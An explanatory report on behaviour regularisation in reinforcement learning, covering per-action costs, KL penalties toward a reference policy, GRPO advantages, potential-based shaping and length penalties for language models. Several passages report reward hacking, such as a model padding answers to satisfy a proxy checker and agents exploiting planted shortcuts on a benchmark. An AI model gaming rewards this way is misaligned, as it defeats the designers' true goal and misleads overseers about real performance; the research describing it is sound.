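# Behaviour regularisation in reinforcement learning: penalties for redundant actions and for departing from expected behaviour

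## What is behaviour regularisation, and why is it needed?

Behaviour regularisation is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. They add terms to the training objective that depend on how the agent acts, regardless of whether it succeeds. Some terms penalise actions, so that the agent takes fewer useless ones, and others penalise departures from behaviour whose consequences people already know. Engineers use these methods for robots, game-playing programs, learning from recorded data and training language models.

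### An agent that searches for answers

In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a language model with a web search tool a question whose answer was a number in a trial's online record. The original model made 15 tool calls. After training, it made 3 at a low-effort setting and 7 at a high-effort setting. All three runs reached the right answer. The original model had fetched the right page by its second call, but seven of its next nine calls repeated a search for the same trial identifier, and three more looked for the name of a field in a single response.

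Reinforcement learning describes such a run in a small vocabulary. The *state* is what the agent has to go on at a given moment, here the question plus every query and result so far. An *action* is one move: a search, a page fetch, a final answer. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. After each action the agent receives a reward r, often zero, and a new state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the run, each shrunk by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

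R = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

### What a reward for the answer leaves out

The simplest task reward for this agent is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This works well for training the agent to answer correctly. *Search-R1* (Jin et al., 2025) used a plain outcome reward and reported average relative gains of 41% on one model and 20% on another over standard methods that retrieve documents for the model to read.

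Under that reward, though, a correct answer earns 1 whether it takes 3 calls or 15. A discount of γ = 0.99 would slightly favour the shorter run, making a reward worth 0.97 after 3 steps and 0.86 after 15. But developers of language-model agents often switch the discount off, so the agent has no reason to prefer the shorter run. *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for example, sets γ to 1.

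An agent rewarded only for its answer may even have a reason to prefer the longer run. If one more search has some chance of rescuing a wrong answer and carries no penalty, the best policy keeps searching up to whatever cap the designers set. Ye and colleagues argue along these lines. They used a language model to judge 221 runs by two models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-using tasks. The judge found at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with a neighbour in 83% of the runs, and marked 68% of all calls as removable. These counts are better evidence of the waste than of its cause, since some over-calling seems to predate this kind of training. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training small models, Verma (2026) describes a search agent that learned from answer quality alone and issued more and more near-identical queries without answering better.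 This evidence is weaker because Verma stopped the run at about step 600 and had paused but not finished the run meant to isolate the effect of a penalty on searches.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner demonstration in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained an agent on factual questions that carried a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label, mixed with untagged maths problems. They then put the tag on school maths problems, where a web search is no help. The agent's search rate was 40.1% with the tag and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was nearly the same (83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without), so a reward based only on the answer would barely discourage the needless searches.

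*LAMB* (2026) counts an action as redundant only when it yields no new information, makes no change that matters to the task and prepares no later step, judged by what the agent could have known beforehand. A repeated call is therefore not always wasteful. The four extra calls in the 7-call run above are a borderline case. Two searches cross-checked the identifier, and two short programs re-verified the field. Whether these calls were worth making depends on the value of checking, which an answer-only reward does not include.

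A reward can also give the wrong score to behaviour it does cover. In training, designers can usually compute only a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the *true reward*, the one they want. Song and colleagues tried a proxy that checked only whether the correct answer appeared somewhere in the response. The model began writing long responses that contained the correct answer among a lot of extraneous material. This is *reward hacking*, behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one.

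Even small errors in a proxy reward can permit reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. A policy optimised for the proxy is hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. On this account, a proxy can track the true reward well in situations the base policy visits but diverge from it without limit in situations the base policy never reaches, which is the main argument for keeping a new policy close to an old one.

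Current agents still exploit such gaps. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges found that the agent had hacked the reward in 57.1% of their verdicts on the final solutions. A prompt that drew the agents' attention to validity cut the rate by only about six percentage points.

### The general objective

Behaviour regularisation answers both problems by changing what the agent maximises:

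maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ c(sₜ, aₜ) − β D(π, π_ref) ) ]

The first term is the task reward. The second is a cost c on actions, for instance 1 for every tool call, weighted by λ. The third is the distance D, in the current state, between the policy and a *reference policy* π_ref that represents expected behaviour, weighted by β. Many methods use only one of the two penalties, which amounts to setting the other weight to zero.

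The weight λ sets how much reward the agent loses per call. At λ = 0.02, a correct answer earns 0.94 after 3 calls and 0.70 after 15, while a wrong guess with no calls earns 0. This encourages the agent to stop early while still rewarding it for being right. At λ = 0.1, a correct answer after 15 calls earns −0.5. The best policy on any question that needs more than ten calls is to give up at once, because even a correct answer would earn less than 0.

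For the distance, the usual choice is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence), the average log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities, with the average taken over the actions of the policy in training:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₐ π(a|s) log [ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ]

Suppose the reference policy searches or answers with equal probability in some state, and the new policy searches with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. It is zero when the policies are identical. Swapping the two policies gives 0.51, so the divergence is not symmetric and therefore not a distance metric. If the new policy takes an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, the divergence is infinite.

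Designers can also leave the task reward alone and impose a limit d on the total cost:

maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

With d = 5 and no discount, the search agent may make five calls per question on average, and within that allowance calls are free. A limit suits a designer who knows what the system can afford, and a weight one who knows what a call is worth. Distance from the reference policy can take the form of a limit in the same way. (Problems with such limits go by the name of constrained decision processes.)

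### What the penalties are for

The most obvious aim is efficiency. Ye and colleagues point out that a wasted call by a language-model agent keeps adding computation, because its result stays in the context and the model processes it again on every later turn. A safety penalty can have the same mathematical form, but c measures harm or danger, such as how close a robot comes to an obstacle, and the designer may accept a longer route to keep c low.

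An agent can be efficient and harmless but still surprise the people around it. In *Reinforcement Learning Your Way*, Maree and Omlin (2022) trained an agent to cross a six-by-six grid while staying close to a fixed mix of 60% straight ahead, 40% right turns and no left turns. In the runs they show, the agent reached destinations on its left by making a series of right turns. They measured distance from the target mix by squared error, which stays finite when the agent turns left, whereas a KL penalty would become infinite because the target gives left turns zero probability. This is a toy problem, but an observer can predict how the agent will move.

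A reference policy can also stabilise training. When Song and colleagues trained a base model with the KL weight set to zero, the model occasionally produced nonsense late in training. Some algorithms periodically reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy, which limits the size of each step without constraining the final policy.

The remaining aim is to protect against errors in the reward, as in the padded answers above, or in the agent's estimate of how much return an action will bring. Errors in the estimate matter most in *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot try actions to correct its estimates. These estimates tend to be too high for some actions that are not in the data, and a policy that picks the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose those actions. The common remedy is to penalise distance from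 the *behaviour policy*, the policy that produced the data.

This last use is the narrow sense of "behaviour regularisation". *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tucker and Nachum, 2019) uses the term this way and presents a common framework for methods that keep a policy near recorded data. From here on, this report uses the broad sense, which covers any penalty or limit on how an agent acts, including those on wasted calls, side effects or distance from a reference policy of any origin.

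The aims can conflict. If the reference policy usually makes 15 calls, the β term penalises the new policy for making only 3. Ye and colleagues, who wanted fewer calls, trained without a KL term.

### Where the ideas came from

Penalising action is an older idea than reinforcement learning with neural networks. In optimal control, the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard design since the 1960s, minimises the squared deviation from a target plus a weighted square of the control effort. The second term keeps the controller from using excessive fuel to correct a small error.

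The distance term comes from work on control in the 2000s. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, credit the KL-regularised objective to Todorov (2007) and Kappen and colleagues (2012), among others. They also note that if the reference policy chooses uniformly among all actions, the KL penalty becomes a bonus for randomness, which many algorithms use to keep the agent exploring.

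Researchers began using the KL penalty on language models when training them from human feedback, where the reward comes from a second model fitted to people's judgements. That reward model is a proxy, and optimising hard against it exposes its flaws. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward at each token, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

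### How the penalties reach the policy

A policy of this kind is a neural network with parameters θ, and the trainer cannot differentiate through a search engine to find out how θ should change. *Policy gradient* methods get round this by sampling. The agent produces an answer y to a prompt x, the trainer computes its total reward R, and the update follows the average of

(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

This makes answers with R above b more probable and answers with R below b less probable. Here b is a *baseline*, a guess at how well the agent normally does, and the difference R − b is the *advantage*. As long as b does not depend on the answer being scored, it only reduces the noise in the update and does not change the update's average direction.

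Earlier practice with language models relied on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. Shao and colleagues removed that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The agent answers the same prompt G times, and the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation:

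Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Every token in the answer receives the same advantage. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that GRPO often needs many samples per prompt, because an answer's score is informative only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt.

Suppose the search agent answers one question four times, first under an answer-only reward and then with a charge of 0.02 per call.

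| Answer | Calls | Answer-only reward | Advantage | Reward with λ = 0.02 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.94 | +0.82 |
| Correct | 7 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.86 | +0.63 |
| Correct | 15 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.70 | +0.24 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.10 | −1.69 |

When only the answer is rewarded, the group's mean reward is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.43, and training reinforces the 15-call and 3-call runs equally. With the penalty, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.41. Training still reinforces all three correct runs, but it reinforces the 3-call run more than three times as much as the 15-call run.

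GRPO applies the distance penalty by subtracting β times the KL divergence from the training objective rather than the reward, so the penalty does not affect the comparison within the group. Developers have chosen very different values of β, from 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* to 0.001 for the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) and 0.0001 or zero, depending on the model, in the work of Song and colleagues.

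Dividing by the standard deviation can make the size of λ irrelevant. If all four answers are correct, or all four wrong, an answer-only reward gives every answer an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, put the share of such groups at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 problems. Adding a penalty per call makes these groups affect training, but their rewards then differ only by λ times the number of calls, so the division cancels λ. A penalty of 0.001 then has the same effect as a penalty of 0.1. This trains the model to make fewer calls, which is intended when every answer is correct, but it also rewards failing with fewer calls when every answer is wrong.

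Designers can avoid that second effect by applying the penalty only to successful attempts. *SAAS* (2026), a method for search agents, subtracts a fixed amount for each unnecessary search only when the answer is fully correct. Designers can also use Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group mean but omits the division, so a small λ has only a small effect.

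## How much task reward does a penalty cost?

The penalty weight λ is the most task reward an optimal agent will give up to avoid one unit of penalised behaviour. If each tool call counts as one unit and λ = 0.02, the agent makes another call only when it expects the call to add more than 0.02 to its task reward. How much task reward is lost therefore depends on λ and on how quickly the benefit of further calls declines.

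Suppose a search agent must decide in advance how many searches to run, and each search independently has an even chance of finding the fact it needs. After n searches it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so its expected return is

1 − 0.5ⁿ − λn

The nth search raises the chance of success by 0.5ⁿ. The best number of searches is the largest n for which this gain exceeds λ.

| λ | Best n | Success | Total penalty | Expected return |
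|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 | 98.4% | 0.06 | 0.924 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 87.5% | 0.30 | 0.575 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty and a cap of 15 searches, the agent would run all 15 and almost always succeed. Cutting the searches from 15 to 6 lowers the success rate by only 1.6 percentage points. Cutting them from 6 to 3 lowers it by another 10.9 points, and cutting them from 3 to 0 lowers it by the remaining 87.5.

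At λ = 0.6, doing nothing is optimal, because one search would incur a penalty of 0.6 and bring in a reward of only 0.5 on average. An agent that learns not to search has solved the problem correctly, so the designer has to lower λ to make it search; more training or a better algorithm won't help. Inactivity can also be a training failure, known as *collapse*, in which the policy avoids the penalty by hardly acting even though a better policy exists. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases, so it helps to work out the optimum for a simple case before concluding that the algorithm is at fault.

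The loss also depends on whether the agent can tell when a search has succeeded. If it can, searching until success takes two searches and earns 1 − 2λ on average, so the agent always succeeds when λ is below 0.5 and never searches when λ is above 0.5. At λ = 0.1, stopping at the first success raises the success rate from 87.5% to 100% and cuts the average number of searches from 3 to 2.

### A higher weight never raises the optimal task reward

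In these examples a higher λ brings fewer calls and less success. The same holds for any task and any cost, as long as the policies are exactly optimal. Take two weights, λ₁ < λ₂, neither of them negative. Write R₁ and C₁ for the expected task reward and cost of an optimal policy at λ₁, and R₂ and C₂ for those of an optimal policy at λ₂. Neither policy can do better at the other's weight than the policy that is optimal there, so

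R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels the task rewards and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C₁ must be at least C₂, so the higher weight never increases the cost. The first inequality then gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ λ₁(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0, so the higher weight never increases the task reward either.

Beutler and Ross proved this in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (1985) for agents that maximise a long-run average reward. The argument does not depend on what the cost measures, so it also covers the weight β on distance from a reference policy. *Bridging the Manifold Gap* (2026) applies it to image editing, where the cost is how much the edited picture differs from the original.

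The same two inequalities also put bounds on the price. Whenever the costs differ,

λ₁ ≤ (R₁ − R₂) / (C₁ − C₂) ≤ λ₂

In the search example, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 lowers task reward by 0.109 and removes three searches. That is 0.036 per search, which lies between the two weights. Setting λ₁ to zero gives a check on a training run, because a new penalty should lower task reward by at most λ for each unit it cuts from the penalised quantity. If a penalty of 0.02 per call cuts the average from 15 calls to 5, the expected task reward should fall by no more than 0.2. If it falls further, the old policy would score better than the new one even with the penalty included, so training has gone wrong.

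The result is compatible with no loss of task reward, because a shorter run may succeed as often as a longer one. This makes penalties on redundant actions attractive, though how many calls they save in practice has to be measured. The result assumes that only one weight changes. If the objective also contains a distance penalty, raising λ cannot increase the task reward *minus the distance penalty*, but it may increase the task reward alone.

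### A step penalty in a grid world

A penalty can change both how much an agent does and how much risk it takes. The standard illustration is a small grid in chapter 17, *Making Complex Decisions*, of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The thresholds below come from the third edition (2010), and other editions give different ones.

The grid is four squares wide and three high, with one blocked square. The agent starts at the bottom left. The top-right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. Every square other than the exits carries the same penalty, so each step reduces the agent's total reward.

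| Penalty per step | Optimal policy |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 0.0221 | Avoid all risk of the −1 exit, however long it takes |
| 0.04 | Take the longer, safer route, with a small risk near the −1 exit |
| Between 0.0850 and 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit, even past the −1 exit |
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |

At the lowest penalties, an agent next to the −1 exit moves directly away from it. This often means walking into a wall repeatedly until a slip carries the agent sideways, but no slip can carry it into the exit. Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, gives the best move in every square. At a penalty of 0.04, an agent in the third square of the bottom row turns back and goes round the blocked square. At 0.1, it goes straight up, past the −1 exit. At the highest penalties, the agent goes right from the start towards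 the −1 exit, which is one step nearer than the +1 exit.

If moves never slipped, the agent would switch exits from the start at a per-step penalty of exactly 2, because the bad exit is worth 2 less than the good one but saves one step. This choice is irrational only if the designer did not intend the penalty for a step to be that large. A robot penalised heavily for time may likewise take a dangerous shortcut or abandon its task, even if its learning algorithm works correctly.

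The optimal policy changes abruptly at the thresholds and stays the same between them, because the value of any fixed policy is a straight line in the step penalty. This property is given as a hint in *Exercise 17.7* of AIMA-exercises, an open collection of problems for the textbook. The line starts at the policy's expected exit reward and falls by its expected number of steps for each unit of penalty. The optimal policy is the one whose line is highest, so it changes only where two lines cross. A designer who tries several values of λ may therefore see no effect over a fivefold range, such as 0.0850 to 0.4278, and then a large effect from a small further increase.

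If each step earned a bonus instead of a penalty, the textbook agent would avoid both exits and stay in the grid forever to keep collecting the bonus.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers often add bonuses of this kind on purpose to guide an agent towards a distant goal. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can go wrong in the same way. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward now has a reward of 2 and a move back still has a reward of −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal.

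Klassen also quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′

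F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal and there is no discount. A move forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a move back now loses 3. Going forward and back therefore reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

The general proof adds up these rewards over a run. For three moves, the discounted sum is

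[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of the states in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. This telescoping works for a run of any length. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. In a run that never ends, the last term goes to zero if the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Either way, the total depends only on the starting state, which the agent does not choose, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

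Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task. A penalty for each call is such a change, since its total depends on how many calls the agent makes.

We can see the difference by trying to write the penalty as a potential. Suppose the potential of a state is −λ times the number of calls so far, with no discount. Each call still reduces the reward by λ, but the final state must have potential zero, so the last step adds back λ for every call. The penalties cancel out, and the agent has no lasting reason to make fewer calls.

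Potential-based shaping can speed up learning. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several algorithms, it produces the same updates as starting the agent with better estimates of each action's return. The ideal potential is the return an optimal agent can expect from each state. Designers don't know this return, but an estimate based on the remaining distance to the goal can help.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for language models in *Length Value Model*. Their model predicts how much of an answer remains. Adding a length penalty to the objective makes shorter answers part of the goal. Using the prediction as a potential would reward progress towards finishing without changing the goal, provided the prediction model stays fixed during training. Zhang and colleagues derived this result but did not train a policy with it.

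In robotics, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successes have come from direct shaping rewards, which lack this guarantee. These rewards are therefore part of what the robot optimises, and the designer should weigh them as carefully as any penalty.

### Why measured costs differ from the theory

Some length penalties clearly reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained with a length penalty. It solved 51.25% of problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with an average of 5,599 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The original model solved 60% with 6,595 tokens. Part of this loss was avoidable. When Zhang and colleagues steered the original model towards shorter answers as it wrote, without retraining it, it solved 54.17% at almost the same length as the penalised model. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the three-point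 gap between the steered and penalised models is weak evidence.

In other experiments, a penalty raises task performance. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained models with several kinds of length penalty at different strengths. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the best penalised version solved 24.7% of AIME 2024 problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version trained under the same setup without a length penalty solved 19.5% and used more than 12,000. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares exact optima. The unpenalised run had not found the best policy for these problems, since training with a penalty found a better one.

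To explain the loss, Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem. As answers grew longer, the most common answer was correct on more problems, but individual answers differed from it more often. Accuracy for a single attempt therefore peaked at an intermediate length. The gain from a penalty did not extend to a smaller model of 1.7 billion parameters, whose unpenalised version matched or slightly beat the best penalised one.

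These scores also come from test problems, whereas the theorem concerns expected reward on the training task. A penalised policy could earn less reward in training than an unpenalised one and still score higher on the test problems.

Limits on answer length are another explanation. A run that reaches the limit usually fails, however promising its reasoning. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that about 10% of a model's answers repeated themselves excessively and became abnormally long. Its reward function gives −1 to any answer over the limit, less than an ordinary wrong answer receives. A length penalty that stops these loops saves tokens and can turn failures into correct answers. Because the loops lower the task reward, an optimal policy would avoid them even without the penalty, which only helps training find that behaviour.

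A penalty might also make learning steadier. The best evidence is that Song and colleagues' model sometimes produced nonsense without a distance penalty. Length penalties appear to make learning less steady. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to any answer over a fixed length. Cutting the limit from 16,000 tokens to 4,000 raised the variance of the advantages from 0.29 to 0.40, which makes updates noisier. Early in training, nearly half of the prompts earned no reward on any of 16 attempts, so the model learned nothing from them.

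Under ordinary GRPO, accuracy kept falling as answers became shorter. Liu and colleagues then scaled the advantages across the whole batch instead of within each group, allowed larger increases in the probability of rare tokens, and dropped prompts whose attempts all succeeded or all failed. With these changes, the model regained its original accuracy with answers more than 70% shorter. The comparison is with the model before this training, so some of the recovery may come from the extra training and not from shorter reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found that, once training worked well, more elaborate length penalties no longer improved the trade-off between accuracy and length and only moved the model to a different point on it, as the theorem would lead us to expect near the optimum.

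The effect of a penalty also depends on the model's earlier training: one that barely lowers task reward for one model can make training fail for another. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applies the same length penalty to two checkpoints of one model. Training from the checkpoint at 50,000 iterations produced an accurate and fast model, but training from the checkpoint at 5,000 iterations failed. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives, and only the later checkpoint could already produce correct answers of medium length.

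The task reward in the theorem is whatever reward the designer put into the objective. If that reward is only a proxy, a penalty can lower it while raising the true reward. A length penalty would have discouraged the padded responses that Song and colleagues' checker rewarded, even if some responses then missed the answer and the average score from the checker fell.

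## What does a penalty for leaving a reference policy do to the learned policy?

A penalty per call makes every call less attractive by the same amount. The effect of penalising distance from a reference policy is harder to see, because the penalty depends on all the policy's probabilities. But when the distance is the KL divergence, a short formula gives the best policy exactly.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

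Consider an agent that acts only once. It takes action a with probability π(a) and receives reward r(a), so it maximises

Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) log [ π(a) / π_ref(a) ]

The probabilities must add up to 1. The standard derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full, enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier μ. At the maximum, every action satisfies

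r(a) − β log [ π(a) / π_ref(a) ] − β + μ = 0

Since β and μ are the same for all actions, the log-ratio must equal r(a)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) over all actions. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r(a)/β) and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

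Suppose the reference policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Best at β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Best at β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.084 | 0.912 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

Lowering the penalty weight β from 1 to 0.25 raises reward by 1.10 and divergence by 2.28. The ratio, 0.48 of reward per unit of divergence, lies between the two values of β, as the inequality for penalty weights requires.

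Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [ π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ] × exp( [r(a) − r(b)] / β )

A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25. At β = 0.001, the weight used in the first *DeepSeek-R1* model, the same advantage multiplies the odds by e¹⁰⁰⁰.

An action that the reference never takes stays at probability zero, however high its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, the best policy does too. This only weakly guarantees variety, because those probabilities can be tiny. Action A has a probability of 0.004 at β = 0.25, but at β = 0.001 its probability is so small that in practice it would never be sampled.

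A very narrow reference policy can harm learning even if it rules out no actions. For bell-shaped distributions over continuous actions, the penalty for shifting the average action grows with the inverse square of the reference's standard deviation. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports an experiment in which the reference's average action stayed fixed while its spread shrank towards zero. The divergence and the gradients exploded, and returns fell.

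Actions with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference. If the reference is uniform, only differences in reward make the probabilities differ, and the three actions above get probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 at β = 1. The divergence from a uniform reference over n actions is log n − H(π), so penalising it is the same as rewarding the policy's *entropy*, H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), which measures how random the policy is.

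Separate training runs that all stay near one reference also stay near each other. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a uniform reference to keep runs similar and strengthened the entropy bonus in states where two estimates of the return disagreed. In simulated control tasks, this reduced the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude and the variance of their returns by about half, but learning needed somewhat more data.

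With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula also gives the accuracy of the best policy. If the reference is correct with probability A, the best policy is correct with probability

A exp(1/β) / [ 1 − A + A exp(1/β) ]

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proposes choosing β, the weight on the KL penalty, from a target accuracy. Reaching 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time, and about twice that if it is right half the time. At β = 0.001, the best policy would almost never fail on a problem that the reference solves once in a million attempts. Models trained at such weights do fail, so something other than the KL penalty limits their accuracy.

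### Decisions with later consequences

Over several steps, an action's reward is no longer a good enough measure of its worth, because the action also affects later rewards and penalties. The same formula holds in each state if Q(s, a), which includes both, replaces r(a):

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s, a)/β )

V is the *soft value* of a state, the most reward, net of penalties for departing from the reference, that the agent can expect from that state onwards. An algorithm can find V and Q by starting from a guess and applying the two equations repeatedly.

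The soft value lies between the average return under the reference's choice of action and the best action's return. It approaches the average as β grows and the best as β shrinks. In the three-action example, the average is 0.35, the best is 2, and the soft value is 0.56 at β = 1 and 1.27 at β = 0.25.

A KL penalty can steer an agent away from states in which good behaviour would be unusual for the reference policy, even if the first step towards them is ordinary. Suppose the agent first chooses between a certain reward of 0.6 and a move into the three-action state, with no discounting, and the reference policy picks each option half the time. At β = 1, the agent slightly prefers the certain reward, because using action C often enough would incur too large a divergence penalty. At β = 0.25, it prefers the three-action state by about 15 to 1.

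### The two directions of KL

The divergence used so far is *reverse* KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the new policy's actions. *Forward* KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's actions.

Suppose the reference solves half its problems by algebra and half by geometry, and the new policy uses only algebra. The reverse KL is log 2, or about 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite. *TMPO* (2026) explains that the two differ because reverse KL weights each log-ratio by the new policy's probability, which is zero for an abandoned method, whereas forward KL weights it by the other distribution's probability. If the new policy adds a method that the reference never uses, the reverse KL is infinite and the forward KL can be finite.

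Reverse KL is often called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering". These labels fit the problem of matching a simple distribution to a complicated one. For example, a single bell curve fitted to two separate peaks tends to settle on one peak under reverse KL and to spread over both under forward KL.

An agent that also maximises reward faces a different problem. With a forward KL penalty and a reference that gives every action some probability, the derivation above gives

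π*(a) = β π_ref(a) / (μ − r(a))

where μ exceeds the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-action example, the probabilities are about 0.33, 0.22 and 0.44 at β = 1, and 0.09, 0.06 and 0.85 at β = 0.25. The worthless action A keeps 0.09, compared with 0.004 under reverse KL. Forward KL preserves more of the reference's behaviour, including its mistakes. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better in training a small model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the policy more random than was useful.

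Both directions treat ties alike. Actions with equal rewards have equal denominators in the forward formula, so they again keep the reference's proportions.

### Does the penalty itself reduce diversity?

Language models trained with correct-or-wrong rewards often improve on *pass@1*, the chance that one attempt is right, but get worse on *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. The usual explanation is that they stop using some of their earlier methods. Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty prevents this loss of diversity or causes it.

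Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) blame reverse KL in *The Choice of Divergence*. After training with reverse KL or no KL term, their models solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before. Their alternative penalises forward KL only on problems that the original model nearly always solves, using answers sampled from that model. It improved both pass@1 and pass@k. However, it also removes the penalty from harder problems, so the gain may not come from switching to forward KL.

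In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy loses diversity because it correctly optimises the objective, not because of the direction of the KL divergence. When β is low, small differences in reward become large differences in probability, while equally good answers keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore raise the reward of good answers that the reference rarely gives. If the reference gives one correct answer five times the probability of another and β = 0.1, the ratio formula shows that adding 0.1 × log 5, or 0.16, to the rarer answer's reward makes the two equally likely. The researchers report that this method produces more diverse language-model and molecule-generating policies with no loss of quality.

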